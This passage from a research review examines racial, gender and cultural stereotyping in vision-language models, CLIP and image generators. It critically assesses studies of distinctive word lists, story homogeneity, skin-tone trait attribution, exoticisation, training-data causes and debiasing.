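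Neither GPT-4o nor InstructBLIP consistently used more words from the competence lexicon for men than for women. Howard and colleagues counted these words in GPT-4o's keywords for men and women across 40 combinations of eight occupations and five categories of age and appearance. Women had more competence words in 34 combinations and the same number in the other 6. The counts are rounded averages and aren't adjusted for length. In InstructBLIP, young women usually had more competence words than young men, but skinny women usually had fewer than skinny men.

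### Distinctive words for Black men, Black women and young Asians

The word lists show more stereotyping than the averages do, partly because Howard and colleagues published only the words that a GPT-4 model picked out as ones that could refer to a stereotype about the group. (The model is listed as GPT-4o in the main text of the paper and as GPT-4 Turbo in an appendix.) When three people judged 300 words, they agreed with 82% of the model's picks, but the model had found only 29% of the words they considered stereotypical.

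The table sorts examples from these lists into the three word classes.

| Group and model | Appearance | Character | Status | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men, open models | dreadlocks, bald, shirtless | streetwise, troubled | low-income, impoverished, janitor | rapper, basketball, marijuana, jail |
| Black men, GPT-4o | muscular | none | working-class, homeless, laborer | basketball, jazz, gang-related |
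| Black women, open models | braids, curvy, busty | bossy, sassy, angry | low-income, maid | inner-city, victim |
| Black women, GPT-4o | braids, afro, curly | none | none | Harlem, malaria, jazz |
| Young Asians, open models | slim, handsome, almond-shaped | conscientious, studious, quiet, polite | educated, accountant | oriental, geisha, karate |
| Young Asians, GPT-4o | none | none | none | calligraphy, samurai, martial |

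In the open models, all three groups have distinctive words in every class. The models use words about poverty for both Black men and Black women, but they also use words about crime for the men and sexualised words for the women's bodies. Young Asians get praise for diligence and restraint, which Howard and colleagues link to the stereotype of Asian Americans as a "model minority".

Models use appearance words for white people too. The lists for white women include "pretty", "dainty" and "porcelain", and those for white men include "balding" and "bearded". White men also get unflattering character words, such as "smug" and "awkward".

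The evidence for the model-minority stereotype is limited because the comparison group for young Asians included old, obese and tattooed people of every race, so the words distinctive to young Asians may reflect youth as well as race. "Studious" and "polite" also appear on the lists for young men of all races. On the lists for Asian men and women of unspecified age, the words about character are more often "nerdy" and "geeky" for men and "submissive" and "obedient" for women.

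Asian people, like Middle Eastern, Indian and Latino people, were often among the groups described with the fewest competence words. A group can have several distinctive compliments and still get fewer competence words overall, because a word such as "conscientious" may be rare in the texts about every group.

GPT-4o's lists for these groups contain no words about character. That may reflect its safety training, but Howard and colleagues mention other possible reasons. GPT-4o supplied much less text, and the filter was itself a GPT-4 model, which might miss the same stereotypes that GPT-4o produces.

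### When is a visible feature a stereotype?

"Braids" is on the list for Black women, but a model that mentions braids may just be describing the picture. Suppose that braids are visible in 300 of 1,000 pictures of Black women and 30 of 1,000 pictures of white women, and that a model mentions them 80% of the time when they are visible. It will write the word 240 times for Black women and 24 times for white women. If the texts are equally long, "braids" will be ten times as frequent for Black women and will make the list, even though the model mentions visible braids at the same rate for both groups.

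If the model instead mentioned white women's braids only 20% of the time, each mention would still be accurate, but its descriptions would focus more on Black women's hair. If it mentioned braids where there were none, it would be adding them based on a stereotype. Telling these cases apart requires knowing which pictures show braids, and PMI uses only the text.

Whether the word is appropriate also depends on the request. A blind person who asks what someone looks like has good reason to want to hear about hair. But a model that answers "braids" when asked for five personality traits has described appearance instead of character. Howard and colleagues pooled the responses to all five prompts before computing the scores, so readers can't tell from their lists whether a word was a good answer to the first request or a bad answer to the second.

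Stereotypes in descriptions of generated pictures may also come from the image generator. GPT-4o's list for White women consists largely of ballet terms, such as "tutu" and "pirouette", while its list for Latina women includes "flamenco" and its list for Indian women includes "bharatanatyam", a classical dance. "Dancer" was one of the eight occupations in that sample, and Stable Diffusion may have drawn the dancers in different costumes for each group. If so, GPT-4o described the costumes correctly and the stereotype was already in the pictures.

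Poverty is a clearer case because a portrait of a worker rarely shows where the person grew up. Fraser and Kiritchenko also found that models tended to give Black characters in their PAIRS scenes difficult, low-income childhoods. The models often called Black people "Black" or "African-American" but didn't call white people "white". Labelling race this way can treat white people as the default, even if each label is accurate.

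### Stories that resemble one another

A model can also stereotype a group without using any particular word, by giving its members nearly identical lives. Psychologists call this homogeneity bias. People tend to see members of other groups as more alike than members of their own. In a study of ChatGPT without pictures, Lee, Montgomery and Lai found that it portrayed African, Asian and Hispanic Americans as more alike than White Americans.

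To measure how similar a model's stories about a group are, researchers have the model write many stories about each group and turn each one into an embedding with Sentence-BERT, a network trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. They then average the cosine similarity between pairs of stories. In *Vision-Language Models Generate More Homogeneous Stories for Phenotypically Black Individuals* (Lee and Jeon, 2024), two stories about a woman called Maya who starts a community garden score 0.97. A story about an ancient map in an attic and one about an inventor in a café score 0.12. A typical pair scores 0.55.

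Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024) first applied this approach to pictures in *More Distinctively Black and Feminine Faces Lead to Increased Stereotyping*, using GPT-4V, OpenAI's 2023 version of GPT-4 that accepts images. They reported that the model wrote more uniform stories about Black people and women than about White people and men. The stereotypes in the stories differed by group but were mostly positive. Stereotyping was also stronger for faces that raters considered more typically Black or more feminine, so it depended on appearance as well as group. Lee withdrew the paper in November 2024.

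Lee and Jeon ran a more controlled test of the effect of facial features. They used pairs of generated faces of Black people, with one face in each pair edited to look more typically Black. GPT-4o mini, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.2 each wrote fifty 50-word stories about each face. In all three models, stories about the more typically Black faces were more alike, but only by 0.04 to 0.15 standard deviations. Stories about women were also more alike than stories about men, and this difference was larger in GPT-4o mini (0.63) and Llama 3.2 (0.40), but not in GPT-4 Turbo (0.15).

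A follow-up that included White people, *Visual Cues of Gender and Race are Associated with Stereotyping* (Lee, Jeon and colleagues, 2025), reversed the racial result. It used standardised photographs of ten Black men, ten Black women, ten White men and ten White women. Four models wrote 50 stories about each person's typical day. In GPT-4 Turbo, BLIP-3 and Llama 3.2, stories about White people were more alike than stories about Black people, by at least 0.15 standard deviations. The fourth model, Ovis1.6, showed no significant difference.

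Women's stories were again more alike than men's in all four models, by at least 0.19 standard deviations. The gender result therefore looks fairly reliable, but the race result differs between studies. The 2025 study used different photographs and mostly different models, and its prompt included the phrase "this American person". Any of these changes could explain why the race result reversed.

Lee and colleagues also looked at what the 2025 stories were about. They used a structural topic model, a statistical method that groups words that tend to occur together into topics and estimates how much of each text belongs to each topic. Four topics were easy to interpret: basketball, art, healthcare and appearance. The only difference that held in every model was that a larger share of the text was about basketball in stories about Black people, by at least 2.7 percentage points.

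The models showed no consistent pattern in how much they wrote about appearance, the topic that matters most for a supposed split between looks and character. BLIP-3 wrote more about the appearance of Black people than of White people, by 5.7 points, but the other models showed no such gap. Ovis1.6 wrote about 2 points more about women's appearance than men's, while Llama 3.2 showed a gap of about the same size in the other direction. Stories about a typical day may leave little room for looks or character. The choice of prompt was limited because small changes in wording often made models refuse.

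Stories about women were more alike than stories about men, even though no topic consistently separated the two. An audit that counted only distinctive words would have missed this. But similarity scores can also be high for trivial reasons, such as when stories open with "In a bustling city" and have a main character called Maya, even if nothing in them is stereotypical.

### Skin tone and the wording of the question

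In *Ask Me Again Differently*, Malik, Abdullah and colleagues (2025) combined valence ratings with pictures of people of different skin tones. For each picture and trait, they asked the model a yes-or-no question rather than collecting free text, and recorded the probability that its answer would begin with "Yes". This gives a result even when the written answer would be "No".

The test uses 50 very positive and 50 very negative traits, such as "honest" and "cruel", from a list that people had rated for valence. It excludes traits that can be judged from a picture, including "happy" and "beautiful", so it covers character and ability but not appearance. Each trait appears in five questions, including "Is the person in the image [trait]?", "Does the person look [trait]?" and "Can this person be described as [trait]?".

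The wording significantly affected the answers. Malik and colleagues treat the five questions as equivalent and sensibly recommend using several in any audit, but the questions differ slightly in meaning. A person can look honest without being honest, so a model could reasonably answer "yes" to one question and "no" to another.

Researchers tested five open models on 5,010 photographs. The photographs for race, gender and age came from FairFace, and those for ten skin tones, from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest), came from another collection. This table gives the percentage of positive and negative traits for which the probability of a "Yes" answer for a group was above the overall average.

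| Group | LLaVA-1.5, positive | LLaVA-1.5, negative | Qwen2.5-VL, positive | Qwen2.5-VL, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 54 | 0 | 54 | 6 |
| Men | 22 | 100 | 26 | 62 |
| White | 82 | 2 | 58 | 4 |
| Black | 44 | 98 | 68 | 46 |
| Middle Eastern | 16 | 98 | 2 | 88 |
| Skin tone 1 | 4 | 58 | 16 | 6 |
| Skin tone 5 | 92 | 0 | 88 | 0 |
| Skin tone 10 | 8 | 100 | 14 | 100 |

Malik and colleagues conclude that models attribute negative traits to darker skin and positive traits to lighter skin. The results for middle and dark tones mostly fit this conclusion, but every model attributed few positive traits to the lightest tone. BLIP-2 also broke the pattern at the dark end, where it gave above-average probabilities to 90% of negative traits at tone 9 but only 10% at tone 10.

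The percentages count traits and don't measure the size of the gaps. A group whose probability was 0.501 for every negative trait, against an average of 0.500, would score 100%. The study's summary score has the same problem. It is the number of traits, out of 100, that differ significantly between groups, averaged over gender, race, age and skin tone. All five models scored between 98 and 100. A trait counts if any of its five questions gives a p-value of 0.05 or less, so even an unbiased model would score between 5 and 23 by chance, depending on how closely the answers to the five questions agree.

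The method description also doesn't seem to match the published percentages. Under the described method, a trait counts for a group if the group is above average on at least one of the five questions. On each question, at least one of the two groups must be at or above their joint average, so the percentages for women and men should add up to 100 or more. For positive traits, they add up to less than 100 in all five models. The percentages would make sense if a trait counted only when the group was above average on all five questions, or if the overall average included the skin-tone photographs.

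The results for skin tone differ from those for race. Qwen2.5-VL assigned above-average probabilities to 68% of positive traits for Black faces, the highest share for any racial group, but to only 14% for faces at each of the three darkest skin tones. The two results come from different collections of photographs, and the skin-tone collection has no race labels. Malik and colleagues didn't control for facial expression in either collection. Dim lighting or a serious expression could account for some of the apparent effect of dark skin.

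## Exoticisation: definition, word lists and evidence from generated images

GPT-4 wrote a self-description of an Asian woman for *Marked Personas*, giving her almond-shaped eyes that convey "quiet strength and wisdom" and dark irises that seem to hold the secrets of her ancestry. The description is full of compliments, but it also exoticises her by presenting her as alluring and mysterious against an unstated norm. Most research on exoticisation has tested text-only models or image generators, so the results apply only indirectly to vision-language models.

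### What counts as exoticisation

"Exotic" comes from a Greek word for "outside", and what counts as exotic depends on who is looking. A sari is ordinary clothing to many people in India and a striking costume to many people in Norway. Research on exoticisation in AI systems takes much of its theory from the literary scholar Edward Said, whose book *Orientalism* (1978) described how the West constructed the East as its opposite. According to *Visual Orientalism in the AI Era* (Zhao and Liu, 2025), Said saw Orientalism as a way of producing knowledge that maintains unequal power, and expected its boundaries to move as power shifts.

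The theory also covers flattering portrayals. *Marked Personas* cites historical research on how romanticised images of Asia and the Middle East served to justify imperialism. *Stereotypically Yours* (2026), a study of AI companions, argues that reducing a group to its best-known cultural traits sets it apart even when nobody disparages it.

Exoticisation can occur with negative stereotyping, sexualisation or a mention of nationality, but it differs from all three. These invented captions describe the same photograph of an accountant in an office.

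| What the caption does | Invented caption |
|---|---|
| Mentions nationality | "An Indian accountant works at her desk." |
| Stereotypes negatively | "An Indian woman struggles with a computer." |
| Sexualises | "A curvy Indian woman leans over her desk." |
| Exoticises | "A daughter of ancient India brings colour to the office." |

*Do Generative AI Models Output Harm while Representing Non-Western Cultures* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2024) defines exoticism as exaggerating or over-representing a few features of a culture in general depictions of it, often at the expense of accuracy. Later research on image generators draws on this definition, which came out of five focus groups with 25 Indian participants, who suggested prompts and discussed the pictures that Stable Diffusion 2.1 generated. Men in the pictures often wore Western clothes, but women nearly always wore saris, even when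 the prompt was "Indian women in suits".

Participants didn't much mind when "Indian woman" produced village women, since most Indians live in rural areas. But they objected when "Indian woman from South Bombay", one of India's richest districts, produced much the same pictures. This gives a way to distinguish exoticism from a reasonable guess about nationality. A generator that draws a sari for the prompt "Indian woman" may be reflecting how common saris are, but that doesn't explain why it would draw one when the user has asked for a suit.

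The participants also noticed errors that most outsiders would miss, such as a sari from one region draped in the style of another. But people from the communities shown don't always agree about which images are harmful. In *Back to the Communities* (2025), a Lebanese participant thought the pictures reflected reality, while a British participant found the same kind of representation harmful.

### Why sentiment scores miss it

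The simplest way to measure exoticisation is with a list of words such as "exotic", "oriental" and "foreign". This can be effective. In the 374-word audit, "oriental" was the word OpenCLIP linked most strongly to East Asian faces. But a model can exoticise people without using any of these words. *Marked Personas* doesn't list "exotic" or "oriental" among the top distinctive words for any group.

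Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky found those words by having GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write 2,700 text-only descriptions of imaginary people in 2022 and 2023. The prompts, such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself", covered 15 combinations of five racial groups and three genders. The researchers treated White people and men as the unmarked defaults. A word counted as distinctive of Asian women if its log-odds score was significant in separate comparisons with texts about White people of all genders and texts about men of all races.

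| Group | Some of the distinctive words |
|---|---|
| White people | blue, fair, blonde, pale, freckles |
| Asian women | petite, almond-shaped, delicate, silky, golden |
| Middle Eastern women | hijab, abaya, modest, flowing, intricate |
| Latina women | vibrant, curves, curvaceous, rhythm |
| Black women | strength, resilience, beautiful, braids, crown |

Every group, including White people, has distinctive words about looks, and the list for Black women also includes praise for character. Cheng and colleagues argue that the kind of appearance words differs by group. They regard the words for White people as fairly objective and the others as comparisons with a White norm. They connect "petite" and "smooth" with Western images of Asian women as docile and sexually available. The words for Latina women fit tropicalism, a trope that combines brown skin, bright colours and rhythmic music.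 The words "culture" and "heritage" also distinguish several groups from White people.

Cheng and colleagues measured sentiment with VADER, a program that scores text from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). GPT-4's descriptions averaged 0.83 and GPT-3.5's averaged 0.93, so a sentiment audit would not flag them. The distinctive words averaged only 0.05, and none was negative. Most of them, such as "almond-shaped" and "abaya", are therefore neutral rather than flattering. Sentiment scores miss exoticisation because compliments raise them and words about bodies, dress and ancestry barely affect them.

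An existing list of stereotypes about Black people did no better. GPT-3.5 used more words from the list when describing White people than when describing Black people, because words such as "tall" and "athletic" appeared in both sets of descriptions. The list also could not detect a text that dwells on a Black woman's "crown" of hair and her resilience.

The statistics on distinctive words show that the words differ between groups, but a person has to decide whether the difference is exoticising. "Almond-shaped" arguably describes eyes just as plainly as "blue" does. The case for calling "heritage" exoticising is stronger, because White people have one too and the models mention it less. All four lists for women also include "her", so the method doesn't fully separate words about Asian women from words about women in general.

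The prompts may also have encouraged some of these words. A model asked to describe itself as an Asian woman, with no other information, has little to write about except race and gender. A photograph would also show clothes, a setting and an activity. Cheng and colleagues tested only English texts from OpenAI models and interpreted them using American stereotypes.

### Sexualised women in Stable Diffusion

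Generated images can sexualise a group without any text. For *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, Ghosh and Caliskan (2023) asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for front-facing photos of people from 27 countries, with 50 pictures per prompt. They noticed the sexualisation by accident, when the model's safety filter replaced some pictures of women with black squares. They then ran the pictures through a classifier that estimates how likely an image is to be "sexy", "neutral" or in one of three other categories.

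| "Woman from ..." | Average "sexy" score | Average "neutral" score |
|---|---|---|
| Venezuela | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| Colombia | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Peru | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Mexico | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| India | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| United States | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| Egypt | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| United Kingdom | 0.16 | 0.89 |
| Ethiopia | 0.14 | 0.91 |
| Japan | 0.13 | 0.90 |

Ghosh and Caliskan conclude that the generator sexualises women of colour, especially Latin American women. Their figures support the claim about Latin American women much better than the general one. They count a picture as sexualised when its "sexy" score is higher than its "neutral" score, and the average scores meet this standard only for women from Venezuela, Colombia, Peru and Mexico. Pictures of Egyptian women had a lower average "sexy" score than pictures of American women, and those of Japanese and Ethiopian women had the lowest in the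 table. For prompts about men, the average was 0.04.

The exact values are doubtful. Probabilities for five exclusive categories should add up to 1, but the two averages for Colombia alone add up to 1.24. The filter probably lowered the highest scores, since it blacked out 17 of the 150 pictures of Colombian, Venezuelan and Peruvian women. Ghosh and Caliskan also looked at the pictures themselves and found that those of American and European women were mostly headshots, while those of Latin American, Indian and Egyptian women emphasised breasts and hips.

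A classifier of sexual content responds to bodies and bare skin, so it would not flag a woman in an elaborate costume. The low score for Japan therefore doesn't show that Stable Diffusion avoids exoticising Japanese women.

*Aesthetics as Structural Harm* found that software flagged pictures of women as sexual more often than pictures of men in both Stable Diffusion 2.1 and the newer 3.5. Both versions also drew "Asian" people with only Chinese, Korean or Japanese features. This leaves out South Asia, Southeast Asia and the Middle East, an omission that a classifier of sexual content can't detect either.

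### Costumes that don't change with the activity

In *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators*, Ghosh, Gautam and colleagues (2025) tested whether exoticism persists when prompts describe people doing ordinary things. Between March and May 2025, they asked Stable Diffusion XL for images of people cooking, hiking, shopping for groceries and doing other everyday activities. The prompts specified people from 13 countries in Asia, Africa, Latin America and Oceania, and from the United States, Britain and Australia.

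They compared these pictures with pictures of a "person from" the same country, using the cosine similarity of their CLIP embeddings. A high score means adding the activity changed the picture little. The average was 0.74 for the 13 countries and 0.40 for the other three. Among the 13, scores ranged from 0.63 for Colombia to 0.88 for Papua New Guinea.

In the generated images, Mexicans wore sombreros at home and at work, and Egyptians on flights wore the striped headcloth of the pharaohs. Papua New Guineans cooked with bare chests and painted faces. Americans and Britons, by contrast, wore aprons to cook and polo shirts to play golf.

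The similarity scores are weaker evidence than the pictures because they compare whole images, including backgrounds and poses. They also lack a necessary control, which is the similarity between pictures generated from the same unchanged prompt. If two pictures for "person from the USA" had a similarity of only 0.45, a score of 0.36 after adding "hiking" would mean that the activity made little difference and that pictures of Americans vary a lot. Ghosh and Caliskan found something similar in Stable Diffusion 2.1, where pictures for a single prompt varied more than ten times as much for Americans as for Papua New Guineans. Low variety is also a problem, but it is different from showing people in a costume regardless of the activity.

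It is also unclear how many pictures the averages represent. The main text gives 25 per prompt, while an appendix gives two per prompt and 960 in total. The DALL-E 3 results are only illustrations, usually one picture per activity, so they can't show how often that generator does the same thing.

A test with hats avoids the problem of the missing control. When Ghosh and colleagues asked for Americans wearing caps, the generators produced caps, but when they asked for Indigenous Americans wearing caps, the people still wore feathered headgear. This also shows that generators can exoticise groups within a country. Within India, they gave a Muslim surgeon a skull-cap instead of a surgical cap. These are selected examples, but each image contradicts the prompt or what the situation requires.

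### Counting cultural symbols

Zhao and Liu looked for particular objects instead of comparing whole images. In September and October 2025, they gave GPT-Image-1, Midjourney and NanoBanana prompts such as "women in China", covering 12 countries and 11 subjects. Only 36 of the 396 resulting pictures were for "women", with 21 for seven countries they call Eastern and 15 for five they call Western. The Eastern group includes Brazil, Russia and Egypt, so it is not a racial category.

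Four generative vision-language models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-VL) counted cultural symbols in the pictures, such as traditional clothes, temples and lanterns, and rated how modern each picture looked, from 1 (fully traditional) to 5 (fully modern).

| People in the picture | Average cultural symbols | Average modernity |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern women | 3.90 | 2.40 |
| Eastern men | 2.52 | 2.79 |
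| Western women | 2.43 | 3.12 |
| Western men | 2.37 | 3.13 |

Eastern women stand out on both measures, while Western women and men hardly differ. This matches the focus groups' complaint that the images showed men in Western clothes and women in saris.

The statistics are less convincing than Zhao and Liu suggest. Their test of whether region matters more for women than for men implies 264 observations, but the study had only 72 pictures of women and men. The test must have counted pictures more than once, probably because several models coded each one, which makes the result look too certain. If each picture counts once, the published averages and standard deviations give a p-value of about 0.13 for the larger regional gap in cultural symbols among women. Another table gives different averages for women (3.67 and 2.54), and that difference isn't significant at the 0.05 level.

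The scores also depend on the counting rules. Each person in traditional clothes counts as a separate symbol, so a picture of five women in saris scores five. Big Ben counts as political and the Eiffel Tower as cultural, which may contribute to one of the paper's main findings, that France and Germany resemble the Eastern countries more than they resemble the United States and Britain. German pictures averaged 3.55 cultural symbols and South Korean ones 3.43. These counts measure how much tradition a picture contains, but a viewer may find a German castle quaint without seeing Germans as alien.

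Two human experts coded 67 of the pictures, and the models' codes agreed well with theirs (0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement). But Zhao and Liu chose pictures on which the models had disagreed. If all four models overlooked traditional Western clothes, for instance, the experts would have been unlikely to see those pictures, because the models would have agreed on them.

### From models that draw to models that read

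Image generators and vision-language models share some parts. Stable Diffusion 2.1 uses a CLIP text network to interpret prompts, so a link between "Mexican" and sombreros could come from associations like those in the contrastive models, or from the part that generates the image. Ghosh and Caliskan acknowledge that their similarity scores might reflect CLIP's biases as well as the generator's.

The two kinds of model also work in opposite directions. Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 pictures of Indian women in a training collection show saris. A generator that always draws the most common case will draw a sari every time. A model that reads images may have learned the same association, but when it is given a picture of one of the other 400 women, its input also includes evidence that she isn't wearing a sari. A generator's exaggeration therefore doesn't show that a vision-language model will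 describe a woman in a suit as traditional.

Models given images of people provide more direct evidence, such as OpenCLIP's score for "oriental" and the open models' use of "geisha" in texts about young Asians, although some of the generated pictures the open models described may already have contained costumes. Neither result shows whether the words persist when the clothes change. Researchers could test this by showing a model the same woman in a sari and in a suit, against the same background, and checking whether it still writes about her heritage when she wears the suit.

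## Training data, debiasing and the spread of associations to other systems

CLIP learns to link faces with words from the captions of its training pictures. Researchers have counted words in those captions, compared models trained on different amounts of data, and edited finished models to weaken the links. Much of this evidence is correlational, so although the data and the models share a pattern, something else could have produced it.

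### How repeated pairings become associations

Suppose a round of training includes a news photograph of a bearded man with the caption "Police arrest terror suspect". Training moves the photograph's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of the other captions in the round. One such step teaches the model little about faces, because it links the caption equally to the man, the police car and the street. But if men who look Middle Eastern appear with such captions more often than other people do, the link to their faces strengthens over many pictures, while the link to the street largely cancels out. Using the face as a clue then helps the model match pictures to captions, regardless of whether the men pictured were guilty, innocent or actors.

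*Weighted Point Set Embedding* gives the result of this process for an ideal model. *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (2024) states that the best possible match score satisfies

$$\frac{\cos(\text{image},\text{caption})}{\tau}=\ln\frac{p(\text{image},\text{caption})}{p(\text{image})\,p(\text{caption})}+\text{constant}$$

The right-hand side is pointwise mutual information, which Howard and colleagues used to find distinctive words. Here it is applied to images and captions, with a natural logarithm. The temperature *τ* is a scaling number, about 0.01 in OpenAI's CLIP. *OODBench* (2026) concludes from a similar derivation that an ideal model ranks the captions for a picture by this quantity.

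If a group appears in 2% of all pictures but in 6% of pictures whose captions mention crime, the ratio is 3, and ln 3 is 1.10. Multiplying that by 0.01 gives a cosine similarity only 0.011 higher than if the group and the word were unrelated. Gaps of about 0.01, which look negligible, can therefore reflect a large imbalance in the training data.

The formula also divides by how common each image and caption is, so a group's match with a word depends on whether the two appear together more often than the group's share of pictures predicts. White people's large share of web pictures therefore doesn't by itself raise their match with every word. Adding more pictures of an under-represented group would also leave an association in place if the new captions repeated the old pattern.

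Real models only approximate this ideal. They also generalise from similar words, so they can link a group to "militant" because the group often appears with "terrorist", even if few captions pair the group with "militant".

### What the captions contain

Hamidieh and colleagues looked for stereotypes in LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned pictures from the web. For each of seven occupations, they selected the captions that contained both the occupation and a gendered pronoun. The pronouns were female in 72% of the captions with "maid", 69% with "nurse" and 26% with "CEO".

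These counts fit OpenCLIP's gender stereotypes, but they cover no adjectives or racial groups, so they can't explain why the model links "porter" with Black faces. They also lack a baseline, the share of female pronouns in all captions. "Assistant" occurred with female pronouns 44% of the time, which looks like a slight link with men but would be a link with women if that share were only 35%.

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* also examined the pictures. One program found nearly 200 million people who appeared large enough to classify, and a second labelled their perceived gender and race. More than half got no racial label because the picture offered too few cues. In a sample of 648 pictures, the second program agreed with human annotators about race almost as well as the annotators agreed with each other (0.64 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement).

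They then searched the original captions for 63 words about crime. Middle Eastern people's share of the pictures with these words was three times their share of all pictures. By the same comparison, Black people's share was 51% higher and men's was 57% higher, while the shares of White and East Asian people were both 22% lower. The result for Middle Eastern people fits OpenCLIP's strong link between "terrorist" and Middle Eastern faces, although the OpenCLIP model that Hamidieh and colleagues audited was trained on a larger collection, LAION-2B. Captions were also more often negative in tone for pictures showing men than for pictures showing women (33% against 21%).

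The topics most distinctive of each group mostly concerned places and activities. They included basketball for Black men, weapons and the military for Middle Eastern men, and anime for East Asian men and women. Topics about looks appeared for both Black women (skin and beauty) and White women (beauty pageants). The topics are weaker evidence than the crime words because they come from descriptions of the pictures by a generative model, InternVL3, which could have introduced some of the stereotypes itself.

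### How much the data predict

The same researchers tested whether a word's gender balance in LAION-400M predicts its gender association in models trained on it. For each word that occurred at least 100 times, they took the pictures with that word in the caption that showed only women or only men, and calculated the share showing women. They also measured how much more closely CLIP matched the word to pictures of women than to pictures of men.

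For 2,261 words, mostly social roles and occupations, a straight line through these points accounted for 71% of the variation in CLIP's gender associations when the test pictures came from LAION-400M, and 57% and 64% when they came from two other collections. The figures for two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion were 63% and 64%.

The paper's headline claim that the data predict 60–70% of gender bias is based on these percentages. The fit was worse for the words that Hamidieh and colleagues compiled, probably because adjectives often describe things other than people, such as "rich" chocolate or a "smart" phone. The researchers also tried to test race, but too few captions paired the words with people who weren't White, and the results were inconclusive. The 60–70% estimate therefore doesn't apply to racial stereotypes, and it probably overstates how well simple counts predict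 the gender associations of adjectives.

The unexplained 30–40% also does not measure how much CLIP amplifies the bias in its data, because a straight line would fit perfectly even if a model exactly doubled every imbalance. The unexplained share could come from indirect links between words, nonlinear relationships or measurement noise.

A strong correlation between training data and a model trained on them is good evidence that the data influenced the model, especially as the training procedure gives a reason to expect this. But proving that particular captions caused an association would require training one model with them and another without, which the annotation study didn't do.

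### Larger datasets and shared impressions

Comparing models trained on different amounts of data comes closer to such an experiment. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, studied 43 CLIP models. They used 1,004 artificial faces that people had rated on 34 attributes, such as "trustworthy", with at least 30 raters per face. For each attribute, they compared how well each face matched two opposed captions, such as "a photo of someone who is outgoing" and "a photo of someone who is shy". They calculated how closely each model's ranking of the faces agreed with the human ranking.

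Other researchers had systematically varied the architecture, dataset size and training length across 27 of the models. The table gives the average rank correlation with human ratings for nine models at each dataset size, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Attribute | Class | 80 million pairs | 400 million | 2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cute | Appearance | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
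| Attractive | Appearance | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Smart | Character | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Outgoing | Character | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Trustworthy | Character | −0.06 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Privileged | Status | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.26 |

Wolfe and colleagues conclude that impressions of traits that can't be seen in a face appear only in models trained on the largest dataset. That is true of "trustworthy" but not of "smart". Models trained on 400 million pairs already agreed moderately with people about "smart" (0.45), and models trained on 2 billion agreed no more closely (0.42). Agreement on "smart" and "attractive" changes in almost the same way as the dataset grows, so the results don't show that models learn about looks first and character later.

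The more consistently people rated an attribute, the more closely the models matched them, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.76 in three model families. Human agreement predicted this match much better than dataset size did. In a combined analysis, a 0.1 increase in human agreement was associated with a 0.11 increase in similarity to people, while going from 80 million to 2 billion training pairs was associated with an increase of only about 0.08. Model size and training length made no significant difference.

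Wolfe and colleagues interpret this as evidence that models learn the biases a society shares. Widely shared impressions should show up more clearly in captions. But there are two other reasons to expect the correlation. When raters disagree, their average is noisy, and no model can match a noisy average closely. People also agree most about visible features, such as age or a smile, which are easier for a model to recognise.

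The attribute "White" is an exception. People agree fairly well about who looks White, but the models trained on 2 billion pairs had an average correlation of 0.00 for this attribute. Captions seldom mention that a person is White, so the models may have had little to learn from. That would fit the earlier finding that CLIP treats White people as the unmarked default.

These correlations show whether a model shares people's impressions of individual faces, but they don't compare racial groups. To compare them, Wolfe and colleagues generated 25 portraits of White people and 25 of Black people with Stable Diffusion XL-Turbo, and scored them with a program trained on the human ratings. The portraits of White people scored higher for "attractive" (an effect size of 0.95), "privileged" (1.54) and "dominant" (1.75), but not significantly higher for "smart" or "trustworthy". This is the opposite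 of a pattern in which White people are described by their character and everyone else by their looks.

Dataset size is also hard to separate from content. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) compared two models with the same architecture, one trained on LAION-400M and one on LAION-2B, which contain different pictures as well as different numbers of them. According to *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, datasets that developers had filtered to improve performance tended to produce more biased models, and more biased models often performed better. The correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.8. A filter that keeps captions closely matching their pictures might also keep the most stereotypical pairs, but these correlations can't confirm that.

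### What happens when researchers remove a bias

Debiasing means trying to weaken unwanted associations in a trained model. In the 374-word audit, Berg and colleagues' gender-debiased model, DebiasCLIP, had the smallest gender differences of the four models but the largest racial differences.

Hamidieh and colleagues compared DebiasCLIP with OpenAI's original CLIP on words that the original linked strongly with men. The gender gap shrank most for White people. The original linked "ambitious" and "rich" most strongly with East Asian faces, but DebiasCLIP linked them much more strongly with White faces. DebiasCLIP also linked "terrorist" even more strongly with Middle Eastern men than the original did, and less strongly with Middle Eastern women.

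Hamidieh and colleagues attribute these changes to the debiasing, but the two models also differ in architecture. DebiasCLIP builds on the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP, whereas they compared it with the original ViT-B/32. A later test gives some reason to doubt that this difference explains the changes. In *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2026) found less racial skew in the unaltered ViT-B/16 (0.575) than in the unaltered ViT-B/32 (0.698). However, they used UTKFace photographs and different captions, so there is still no proper before-and-after comparison.

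The newest methods reduce bias with less damage to the model's other abilities. Han and colleagues adjust CLIP separately for each search. If the search seems likely to favour a demographic group, their method penalises results from over-represented groups. Otherwise, it only tries to improve the match. In a test on age bias, applying the penalty to every search cut accuracy on a standard image-recognition test from 70% to 54%.

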